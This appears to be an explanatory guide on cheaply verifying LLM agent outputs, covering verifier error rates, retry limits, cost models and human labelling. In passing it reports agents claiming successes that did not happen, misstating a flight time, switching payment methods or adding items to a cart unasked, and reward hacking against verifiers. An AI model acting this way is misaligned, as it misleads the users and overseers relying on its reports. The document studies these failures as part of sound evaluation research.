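# Cheap Verification of LLM Agent Outputs as a Thesis Topic

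## What it means to verify an agent's output

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (a search engine, a code runner, an airline's booking system) and acting on the results. Verifying its output means finding out whether its finished work is correct. This is the slow part of much of what agents now do. In software, as Osmani wrote in *Agentic Verification* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from writing code to knowing that the code is right, and having a person read the changes, run the tests, try the program and report the bugs is the slowest and most expensive way to know. Researchers working on cheap verification look for ways to shorten this process without letting more mistakes through.

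*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks an agent to move booking 123 to 7 March. The agent looks up the booking and finds a $200 ticket to Los Angeles on 5 March. It tells the customer what it found, says the change costs $50, and asks whether to go ahead. When the customer agrees, the agent calls the tool that changes the booking, then reports that the flight is now on 7 March and the fee has gone through. The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of the task, each action and everything that came back.

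The final output of such a run has two parts, a message to the customer and a changed row in a database, and they can disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, counts only the database as the outcome, so if an agent announces a booking, the reservation must actually exist. Anyone who judges runs by their last message will miss many failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) searched 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark for closing messages that claimed a success the database did not show. Runs with such messages made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user could check the state independently.

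A verifier is any procedure that takes a task and an agent's work and judges whether the work is correct. It can be a program, a model or a person. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function V(g, τ), where g is the goal and τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T) is the trajectory, which alternates between screenshots and actions over T steps. In the simplest case, V returns 1 or 0. If an agent is asked to change a flight booking and no screenshot shows the booking afterwards, the verifier cannot tell from τ whether the change went through, and it also needs access to the airline's system.

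### Outcome and process

Outcome verification judges whether the finished result meets the task. Process verification judges the steps that led there. Rosset and colleagues report both, because the answers often differ. Their outcome score is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Their process score comes from a rubric, a list of separate criteria that each carry some points:

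process score = points earned ÷ points available

with any criterion that turned out not to apply left out of both sums. A rubric for the rebooking might give 2 points for finding the right booking, 3 for quoting the fee correctly, 3 for getting consent and 2 for making the change. An agent that quoted $150 instead of $50 and did everything else properly would score 0.7.

An agent can follow a good process and still fail. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login and the agent has no password. It still gets full marks for process. That score is useful for deciding whether to improve the agent or give it a password, but the customer cares about the outcome score.

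The reverse case is more worrying, because it looks like success. In one benchmark run that Cao and colleagues describe, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest economy flight the next day. The agent told him the second leg left at 5 pm, although the tool had returned 23:00. When the system refused his travel certificate as payment, the agent switched to his gift card without asking. The final database matched the benchmark's expected result, so the run got full marks.

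Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. Across three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since overtaken), they found it in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had passed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect score. Both figures need careful reading, because Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for any violation, however small, and one frequent violation in *Willful Disobedience* was sending the user text in the same message as a tool call, which the protocol forbids but which may harm nobody. How much the process matters depends on which rules the user needs the agent to follow.

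### Counting a verifier's mistakes

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 rebookings. An expert thoroughly examines and labels each attempt, and her labels serve as the ground truth, the answers counted as correct when scoring a verifier. A cheap verifier then judges the same 100 attempts.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run is correct | 72 | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
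| Run is wrong | 8 (false positives) | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of runs that are correct before any checking, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong runs that the verifier accepts, is 40% (8 of 20). The false negative rate, the share of correct runs that it rejects, is 10% (8 of 80). The eight wrong runs that the verifier accepted make up 10% of the accepted runs, and they are escaped defects if nothing else catches them.

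That last figure depends on the agent as much as on the verifier. If the agent is weaker, with a base rate of 50%, the same verifier accepts 45 correct runs and 20 wrong ones. This means 31% of the runs it accepts are wrong, even though its two error rates are unchanged. A verifier that is good enough for an agent on easy tasks may therefore be useless for the same agent on hard ones.

People often want a single number, and the simplest is the share of runs on which verifier and expert agree, here 84%. It flatters. A verifier that accepted everything without looking would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give. The verifier accepts 80% of runs and the expert approves 80%, so if the two were unrelated they would both approve a run with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement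 is 0.68, and

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The verifier that accepts everything gets 0.

Kappa does not separate the two kinds of mistake, accepting a failed run and rejecting a successful one. Rosset and colleagues tested several verifiers on 140 web tasks, and two of them had kappas of 0.43 and 0.44, but the first accepted 10% of the failed runs and the second accepted 22%. That difference matters a great deal if a wrong booking does far more harm than an unnecessary second check. A kappa of 1 is also not a realistic target. On another set of 106 tasks, two human annotators working independently reached a kappa of only 0.57 with each other on outcomes, and 0.45 on whether the process was sound.

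### Programs, models, people, and what each one costs

The cheapest check to run is usually a program. For the rebooking, a few lines of code can compare the date in the database with 7 March at almost no cost and give the same answer every time. But someone has to write that code for each task, and it checks only what its author thought of. A date comparison would have passed the agent that gave the wrong departure time. Programs can also reject good work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written. Running costs are not always negligible either. Osmani notes that end-to-end tests, which operate a whole application as a user would, are slower and flakier than tests of single functions.

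A model can read a free-form report or a screenshot, and can accept an answer that nobody anticipated. But its verdicts vary from one run to the next, and someone must compare them with human judgements before relying on them. The time and effort required vary widely. Advani trained simple classifiers on word patterns that take about a millisecond per trajectory, some 3,300 times faster than asking a language model. The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, took its human designer three weeks and 32 experiments, and checking one typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

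Most deployed agents still depend on people to evaluate their output. Human evaluation takes the least work to set up and can handle the widest range of tasks, but it is slow and expensive, the right person may be hard to find, and people miss mistakes.

"Cheap" has to cover the total cost of building the verifier, running it, waiting for it, and dealing with its errors. The cost of errors is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear on the bill for model calls. On the 140 web tasks, an older and much simpler verifier called WebVoyager, which shows a model the screenshots together and asks for a verdict, accepted 45% of the failed runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted 1%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected 32% of the successful runs, against 24% for WebVoyager, and someone has to review those runs or discard them. Which verifier is cheaper depends on the cost of a wrong booking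 and the cost of reviewing a rejected run, and no benchmark provides either figure.

### Why checking can be easier than doing, and often is not

The hope is that checking an output takes less work than producing it. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as one example and a website like Instagram as another, since the site takes a team of engineers years to build but anyone can quickly see whether it works. The second example overstates how easy a website is to check. Ten minutes of clicking will show that photos load, but not whether one user can read another's private messages, because ruling that out means accounting for everything anyone might try.

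A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find because the rules are complete and the grid contains everything the checker needs. If either condition is missing, this advantage shrinks. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a bare final answer to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard to check as to find, since the checker has to derive it again, but that an answer key makes the check trivial. Many agent benchmarks have such a key in the form of the expected final state of a database, but requests from an airline's real customers do not. Results that depend on the key therefore provide little evidence about checking live work.

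For some tasks, checking an output takes almost as much work as producing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of translation and of extracting one number from a particular table in each of a million PDFs, where checking any number requires someone to open the PDF and find the table. A second model helps check such work to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's, which can be measured, so the essay seems to go too far in calling this kind of checking circular. In medicine, checking may even be harder than producing. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, observe that a model produces a diagnosis easily, while judging it takes a clinician's knowledge.

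Agents add their own difficulties to verification, the first of which is that a request may not specify what counts as correct. An agent asked where NeurIPS 2025 takes place might give the main venue but omit the secondary one in Mexico City. An agent asked to book a restaurant table through one site might book it through another. Rosset and colleagues had to choose a rule for such cases, and they judge the output by the user's main intent. Anthropic considers a task well-posed if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and many ordinary requests would fail that test.

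Verifying an agent's output also means checking what the agent did besides the task. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, also put the sensor in the cart. Checking the comparison would not reveal this. A checklist written from the request alone would not mention the cart either, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. The checker therefore has to read the whole record for unexpected actions.

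That record can run to hundreds of steps, and the decisive evidence may be in a single screenshot. One agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set every filter correctly and sorted by price, but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. A human annotator at first trusted the run because the method looked right.

An agent's correct answer can become wrong before anyone checks it, because a flight sells out, a web page changes, or a shop drops a product. The checker then has to work out what the agent could have seen at the time, which the live website no longer shows.

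### History: from school mathematics to agents

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early and influential learned verifier, a model trained to judge outputs. They collected 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, then trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the first model again wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, a method now called best-of-N. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

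Two of their observations still hold. Some solutions were labeled correct because they reached the right answer, even though their reasoning was faulty. And results got worse when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, because the search began to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This was an early case of what people now call reward hacking.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) examined faulty reasoning by comparing training on final answers with training on the steps. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Both methods produced about equally accurate final answers, but among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had trained on final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best model trained with step-level feedback. The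 annotators disagreed often enough to leave both figures uncertain. Surprisingly, the predictions of reward models trained only on cheap final-answer labels matched the human step labels more closely than the labels used in training, which is encouraging for anyone with a small budget. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result might be specific to their data set.

Applying the idea to agents has been harder. Rosset and colleagues report that WebVoyager's 2024 verifier reached a kappa of 0.70 with human judges on WebVoyager's own 300 tasks. On Rosset and colleagues' 140 tasks, with a different agent and a newer judge model, the kappa was 0.31. A kappa measured on one set of runs may not hold for another. On a 2025 benchmark of 1,302 expert-labelled web runs, no model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures.

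By October 2026, the verifier had become an agent too. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that inspects the environment or the recording, writes its rubric, and then chooses whether to look at the screen or run code for each unresolved requirement. If it still has access to the live environment, such a verifier can collect evidence missing from the trajectory, such as the current state of booking 123. This takes many steps, each of which adds time and expense.

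## Working out whether a cheaper check would pay

Building a verifier can take weeks, as the Universal Verifier did, but an hour of arithmetic beforehand will often show whether it could be worth building. The arithmetic needs the agent's base rate, the verifier's two error rates, the price of a check, the price of a human review and the cost of an escaped defect. A student will have to guess some of these, but the calculation also shows which guesses matter.

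### How many accepted outputs are correct

Let p be the base rate, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. The verifier accepts correct runs amounting to p(1 − b) of the total and wrong runs amounting to (1 − p)a, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct, known as the verifier's precision, is

p(1 − b) ÷ [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong runs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the share of accepted runs that are correct is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%. On harder tasks, where the agent is right 10% of the time, that share falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%.

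The formula is easier to think about as odds. Among accepted runs, the ratio of correct to wrong is p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/a, so the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct run by (1 − b)/a, here 4.5. Halving the false positive rate doubles this multiplier, while eliminating false negatives only raises it to 5. For 95% of accepted outputs to be correct, with b still at 10%, the false positive rate must be about 7% if the agent is right 60% of the time. If the agent is right only 10% of the time, the rate must be about 0.5%, so a proposal to filter the output of an agent that mostly fails depends on whether a verifier can achieve that rate.

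Passing some checks hardly changes the odds that an agent's output is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents add features to a program in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A passing self-test therefore multiplied the odds by only about 1.1. Choosing better tests helps, up to a point. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, found that of the patches for which the agent had run the file or module containing the hidden tests and seen a pass, 28% were still wrong.

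### The ceiling on retrying

An obvious remedy is to run the agent again whenever the verifier rejects its work. The verifier accepts a given attempt with probability s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. The probability that the first acceptance comes on attempt k and is correct is (1 − s)^(k−1) × p(1 − b). Summing over k gives p(1 − b)/s, the same formula as above. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a law of this kind in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, as part of a general theory of what agents cost to run.

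Retrying still helps. The agent that is right 10% of the time would need 1/0.27 = 3.7 attempts on average to get an answer accepted, and that answer would be right 33% of the time. Allowing more retries would not raise its accuracy above 33%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this increase in accuracy, here 23 percentage points, the verifier gain. One round of checking is enough to estimate it, and across 144 pairs of solver and verifier it predicted well how much retrying up to ten times would help. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, and tended to be largest when the verifier came from a different family of models.

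Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan ran the best-known experiments on the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the few that the problems originally had. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They used the original tests as the verifier and the full set of tests as ground truth. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

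They then gave one point for a correct solution and deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong solution that passed the tests. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though computing was counted as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

More attempts lower the precision of what the user receives, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and the verifier has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. After one attempt each, 45% of tasks have a correct accepted output and 10% have a wrong one. With unlimited retries, these rise to 65% and 35%. Retrying adds more wrong outputs than correct ones because most of the tasks with no accepted output after the first attempt were hard.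 Precision falls from 82% to 65%.

Stroebl and colleagues studied small problems with human-written tests and models that are now old. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extended the analysis to seven benchmarks and several kinds of verifier, and found a complication for anyone filling in the formula. On HumanEval+, the share of wrong solutions that passed the original tests rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite 2024 finding because Stroebl and colleagues measured wrong solutions as a share of all accepted solutions. A strong model produces few wrong solutions, but they are harder to catch. If, for illustration, 10% of the weak model's solutions and 90% of the strong model's were correct, and the tests accepted every correct solution, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be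 wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

So a false positive rate measured on last year's agent is probably too low for this year's. If the verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, adjusting the passing score for each agent can partly correct this. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) and found that, with a fixed passing score, 16 let through more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. After the passing score was adjusted so that each generator's correct answers passed at the same rate, only 9 did.

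Asking more judges can also raise the ceiling if the extra votes lower the ratio of a to 1 − b. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, replacing one call to a language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.75 for wrong answers and by 1.07 for correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, a slightly worse ratio at nine times the price. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the judges make.

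The ceiling applies to a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. Best-of-N depends instead on how often the verifier's top-scored answers are correct. One combined score did better than the judges on MATH-500, picking correct answers 86–93% of the time against about 81%, but worse than a single judge call on GPQA, at about 43% against 46–49%.

If many tasks share one budget, the order of attempts also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that trying every open task once before retrying any solves more tasks than finishing one at a time, because a task that has already failed is more likely to be hard. In a simulation on 1,319 school mathematics problems, the verifier accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. With a budget of 1,319 attempts, trying every problem once solved 77% of them, while finishing one at a time solved 68%.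 With more attempts, both orders levelled off at 90%, whereas a perfect verifier would have allowed 99%.

### A costed example

A verifier's precision is not enough to decide whether to use it, because the runs it rejects also cost money. Suppose 700 of 1,000 runs are correct. A human review costs $10, a defect that ships costs $200, reviewers miss 20% of the defects they are shown, and redoing faulty work is free. The verifier costs 10 cents a run. The user ships whatever it accepts and sends the rest to human reviewers.

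| Policy | Verifier | Human review | Escaped defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | – | – | 300 × $200 = $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Review everything | – | 1,000 × $10 = $10,000 | 60 × $200 = $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Verifier, a = 5%, b = 20% | $100 | 425 × $10 = $4,250 | 72 × $200 = $14,400 | $18,750 |
| Verifier, a = 30%, b = 20% | $100 | 350 × $10 = $3,500 | 132 × $200 = $26,400 | $30,000 |

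The better verifier accepts 15 of the 300 wrong runs and rejects 140 of the 700 correct ones. People then review the 140 + 285 = 425 rejected runs and miss 57 of the 285 defects, so 15 + 57 = 72 defects escape. The worse verifier accepts 90 wrong runs and rejects the same number of correct ones. People review 140 + 210 = 350 runs and miss 42 of the 210 defects, so 90 + 42 = 132 defects escape. Using the worse verifier costs $8,000 more than having people review everything, even though each check costs a hundredth of a human review.

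According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a review pays if the chance that the item is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the price of the review and L is the loss from an error. In this example, a review costs $10, an error costs $200, and reviewing a group of runs removes 80% of its defects, so review pays when more than $10 ÷ (0.8 × $200) = 6.25% of the group is wrong. Of the runs the better verifier accepts, 2.6% are wrong (15 of 575), so it makes sense to ship them without review. Of the runs the worse one accepts, 13.8% are wrong (90 of 650), so people should review those as well, and using that verifier saves no reviews.

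With the false negative rate b at 20%, the total cost is $16,500 plus $450 for each percentage point of the false positive rate a, so the verifier stops being cheaper than full review when a reaches about 12%. Each percentage point of b adds only $70. Making the verifier free would save $100, less than a quarter of the saving from lowering a by one point, so falling verifier prices would change little here. The user could pay up to $3.35 a run for the better verifier and still spend less than on full review. A thesis that cut the price of this check tenfold but let a rise by one point would increase the total cost.

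The cost of a defect is usually the least certain input, so it helps to work out which option is cheapest across a range of values. If a defect costs less than about $19, shipping everything unchecked is cheapest. Above about $471, having people review everything is cheapest. Between those figures, the better verifier is cheaper than either option, while the worse one is cheaper than both only between about $21 and $89.

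The other assumptions matter less when comparing full review with the better verifier. The verifier is cheaper whether reviewers miss none of the defects or half of them. It is still cheaper after charging for redone work, because reviewers find slightly fewer defects to redo when the verifier goes first. But a low enough base rate of defects can make the verifier more expensive than not checking at all. If the agent were right 99.5% of the time, shipping all 1,000 runs would cost $1,000 in escaped defects, while reviewing the better verifier's rejections would cost about $2,000, nearly all of it spent on correct work.

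### How long a check is worth

A review in that example takes a fixed amount of work, but a real reviewer can look for two minutes or for forty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the choice with a theory of search that goes back to work for the US Navy in the 1940s. A draft contains a defect with probability q, which is 1 − p in the earlier notation. If there is one, the checker takes t minutes on average to find it, and the chance that she has still not found it after V minutes is e^(−V/t). A defect she finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes, often of somebody else's time. The expected cost of checking and its consequences is

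V + q[(1 − e^(−V/t))R + e^(−V/t)c]

One more minute of checking saves q(c − R)e^(−V/t)/t minutes in expectation, and she should stop when that falls to one. If it is below one at the very start, she should not check at all. This happens when the error rate is below

q₀ = t ÷ (c − R)

When q is above q₀, the best checking time is V = t × ln(q/q₀). With this checking time, the chance that a defect is present and missed, q × e^(−V/t), equals q₀ for any q above q₀.

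Lijo's example has t = 5 minutes, R = 10 and c = 600, so q₀ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The checker should spend 12.3 minutes on each draft if the agent errs in 10% of them, and 0.8 minutes if it errs in 1%. The better agent saves her 11.5 minutes a draft, but 0.85% of the finished drafts contain a defect in both cases. Escaped defects only start to fall once the agent's error rate drops below 0.85%, when she stops checking.

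A faster check helps the reader. If a better tool halves t to 2.5 minutes, q₀ also halves, to 0.42%, and checking the agent that errs in 10% of drafts takes 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3. This is the best theoretical argument for working on verification instead of waiting for better agents. It depends on the assumptions that a draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and the chance of finding a defect follows the exponential curve. The checker is also assumed to know the true error rate, decide in advance how long to look, and minimise expected minutes, including the downstream ones.

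The result still roughly holds when some of these assumptions are relaxed. If the checker stops as soon as she finds a defect, the escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are defective and 0.60% when 30% are, so it is slightly higher with a better agent. With other detection curves, the escape rate drifts and the logarithm no longer holds. Lijo has not properly tested whether the escape rate is flat. It also seems unlikely to be flat for checks that run out, such as comparing a fixed list of figures, because the checker has nothing left to search once she finishes the list.

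The assumption about whose minutes count may be the weakest. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker and an institution with different interests, and shows that handing work to an AI can benefit the worker while harming the institution. In the model, a small change in either the worker's or the AI's ability can also make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's work to delegating without checking. An employee who never hears about escaped defects will behave as if c were small.

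### When the checker has the error rate wrong

The checker also has to know the agent's error rate, q, and underestimating it can waste more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, underestimating q by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of visible work per draft but adds 33.5 minutes in total once the extra defects are counted, provided the true error rate is more than ten times q₀. Overestimating it by a factor of ten adds 7 minutes.

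Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. One Claude model reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief had nine figures from the filings of three companies, and some had one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. At those values, checking all nine figures is worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong.

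The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that the error rate was higher, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the model predicts a gradual one. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from nothing to all nine somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. When the true rate was 30% but the reviewer had been told 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when it had been told the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. Because looking up all nine lines always exposed the error, the experiment could not show whether escapes stay flat when a search can never be complete.

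In a further comparison, the check was a waste of money. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, and having it draft and the other model review cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer write the brief alone. But someone has to audit drafts to learn that the check is unnecessary. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below q₀ requires auditing about 3/q₀ drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. For a threshold of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts.

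### The break-even defect cost

Few people know what a defect costs them, so Lijo proposes reporting the break-even defect cost, the point at which the decision changes. It is the time saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks breaks even at 18/0.03 = 600 minutes per defect. If a defect takes longer than that to fix, the tool loses time overall. The same calculation works in money. In the costed example, the better verifier saves $5,650 in checking compared with full review but lets 12 more defects through, so it breaks even at $471 per defect. A student can report this number for any new verifier without having to justify a particular cost per defect.

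Lijo also reworks the review times in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, while GPT-5, the model in the original study, takes about 4.5 minutes to produce one. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the 61% that did not beat the expert's own work, the whole process is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If every draft is good enough or trivial to fix, it is 3.56 times as fast. GPT-5 is no longer a strong model, but a better one would barely raise this upper limit. Even a perfect agent that answered instantly would raise it only to 404/109, or 3.7. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's limit to 6.8. These figures all use the time experts took to grade outputs as a stand-in for review time, and they assume that review catches everything.

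## Getting reliable labels to test a verifier against

The cost calculation needs a verifier's two error rates, and measuring them requires a set of runs already known to be right or wrong. Two such sets have already come up: AgentRewardBench (2025), which has 1,302 expert-labelled web runs, and CUAVerifierBench (April 2026), the 140 and 106 web runs on which Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough protocol, which produced 1,019 labelled runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu.

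| Set | Runs | Agents | Labellers | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 | four models | experts | 89% |
| CUAVerifierBench, internal | 140 | Fara-7B | in-house experts | – |
| CUAVerifierBench, external | 106 | Fara-7B | two contractors per run, a third for ties | 79% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,019 | four model families | three graduate students per run | 83% |

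### Choosing the runs

The runs should come from agents like those the verifier will check. Every run in CUAVerifierBench comes from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, so error rates measured there may not hold for a stronger agent, whose wrong answers can be harder to catch, as Iyengar found. Sun and colleagues used Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models of varying ability and got plenty of both successes (43%) and failures (57%). Weak agents are a convenient source of failures, but these may be easy to spot, so it is worth reporting the false positive rate for each agent separately.

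In AgentRewardBench, 707 runs, about half the set, went over the step limit, and the experts labelled 94% of those as failures. A verifier that only counted steps could therefore judge most of those runs correctly.

The tasks need screening too. Sun et al.'s annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and their colleagues removed the ambiguous and impossible ones, leaving about 800. A filter then dropped runs in which a website blocked the agent or the machine froze. This screening makes the labels cleaner, but a deployed verifier will encounter vague requests and frozen machines, so its error rates may be higher in deployment than in testing.

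The sample must also include both runs that the existing checker passed and runs that it failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. This shows how often the benchmarks fail good work, but not how often they pass bad work.

### Who labels, and what it costs

Sun and colleagues employed six computer science graduate students, who first tried out the applications. The students then read every screenshot, thought and action in a run and wrote down the reasons for their verdict. Including all later reviews, labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set.

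Less specialised labellers can do the job with training and testing. The contractors on the 106-run set practised on ten runs with known answers. *DigiData* (2025), a data set for agents that operate phones, used more than 100 contractors, who had to pass a test based on runs the research team had labelled. As a rough guide to prices, Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human evaluation of 300 web runs for $3,500 and further runs for $10 each.

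Language models can do some of the labelling. Dong and colleagues had two models from different companies label all 150 runs. People then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed, which left 46 that no person had to read. Both models could make the same mistake, and the sample of 30 is the only protection against that.

People should label each run before they see a model's label. Two annotators checked 100 runs for *Harness-Bench* (2026) without seeing the model's labels, and both agreed with the model on 96, which is real evidence that the model labels well. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), models first proposed the step at which each run went wrong. The final human labels did not consistently follow any one model's proposals, so wholesale copying is unlikely, but testing whether the proposals influenced the annotators would require a second group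 who never saw them.

Reviewers also change simple labels less often than detailed ones. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, five authors reviewed all 1,000 runs and changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels. They changed 165 of the roughly 1,500 finer labels, which describe the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm in each unsafe run. The reviewers started from the existing labels, so both counts may understate the number of wrong labels. A student with a small budget should get the pass-or-fail label right before adding more detailed ones.

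### What counts as success

Sun and colleagues fail a run if the agent did not obtain or confirm its answer in the environment, even when the answer is right. Rosset and colleagues forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, but not one that buys an unrequested warranty with the product. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of 272 desktop runs, counts a run as successful only if it leaves the computer in the state the user asked for, without harmful side effects.

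An agent that answers correctly from memory fails under the first rule but might well satisfy a user. The verifier therefore has to apply the same rule as the labellers, or some of its measured errors will just reflect the difference between their rules. Sun and colleagues put their rule in every model judge's prompt.

Process is harder to label. Rosset and colleagues' annotators scored each run against a rubric, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as a good process. Two annotators' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so they often fell on opposite sides of that threshold, and the resulting good/bad labels had a kappa of only 0.36.

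### Settling disagreements

In Sun and colleagues' project, all three annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs that reached them. Two senior researchers discussed each of the other 282 and decided together. They discarded 109 runs that still had quality problems. When reviewers later rechecked 373 difficult runs, they found 18 wrong labels, or about 5%.

*DigiData* uses a rule that takes less work, counting a run as successful only if both reviewers say it is. This suits training data, where including a bad example may do more harm than losing a good one. But in a test set, every good run that one reviewer misjudges is labelled a failure, and a verifier that correctly accepts it is counted as making a false positive. Publishing each reviewer's labels lets others apply a different rule.

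### Correction or anchoring?

Annotators judged the 106 external runs of CUAVerifierBench in two stages. First they saw the task, the run and the rubric without any scores. Then they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed. The kappa between annotators and verifier rose from 0.39 in the first stage to 0.63 in the second. The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, about one in six. Of these changes, 33 brought them into agreement with the verifier, and 31 of those 33 were from success to failure.

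Some of this was certainly correction. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS pickup point, then went back to the screenshots and found that none showed those services. The annotator had filled the gap with what seemed likely. In another run, the agent had found a list of Brooklyn maps but never gave it to the user.

But anchoring, where annotators are swayed by an opinion they have already seen, would produce much the same pattern. The Universal Verifier's mistakes are mostly wrong rejections, so an annotator who simply deferred to it would relabel good runs as failures. Nearly all the changed labels did go from success to failure.

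Agreement between the annotators does not settle the question. They disagreed on 22 runs before seeing the verifier's reasoning and 18 afterwards, yet their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. This can happen because success verdicts had become rarer, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Even a clear rise in kappa would have been weak evidence, since two people who defer to the same verifier also agree with each other.

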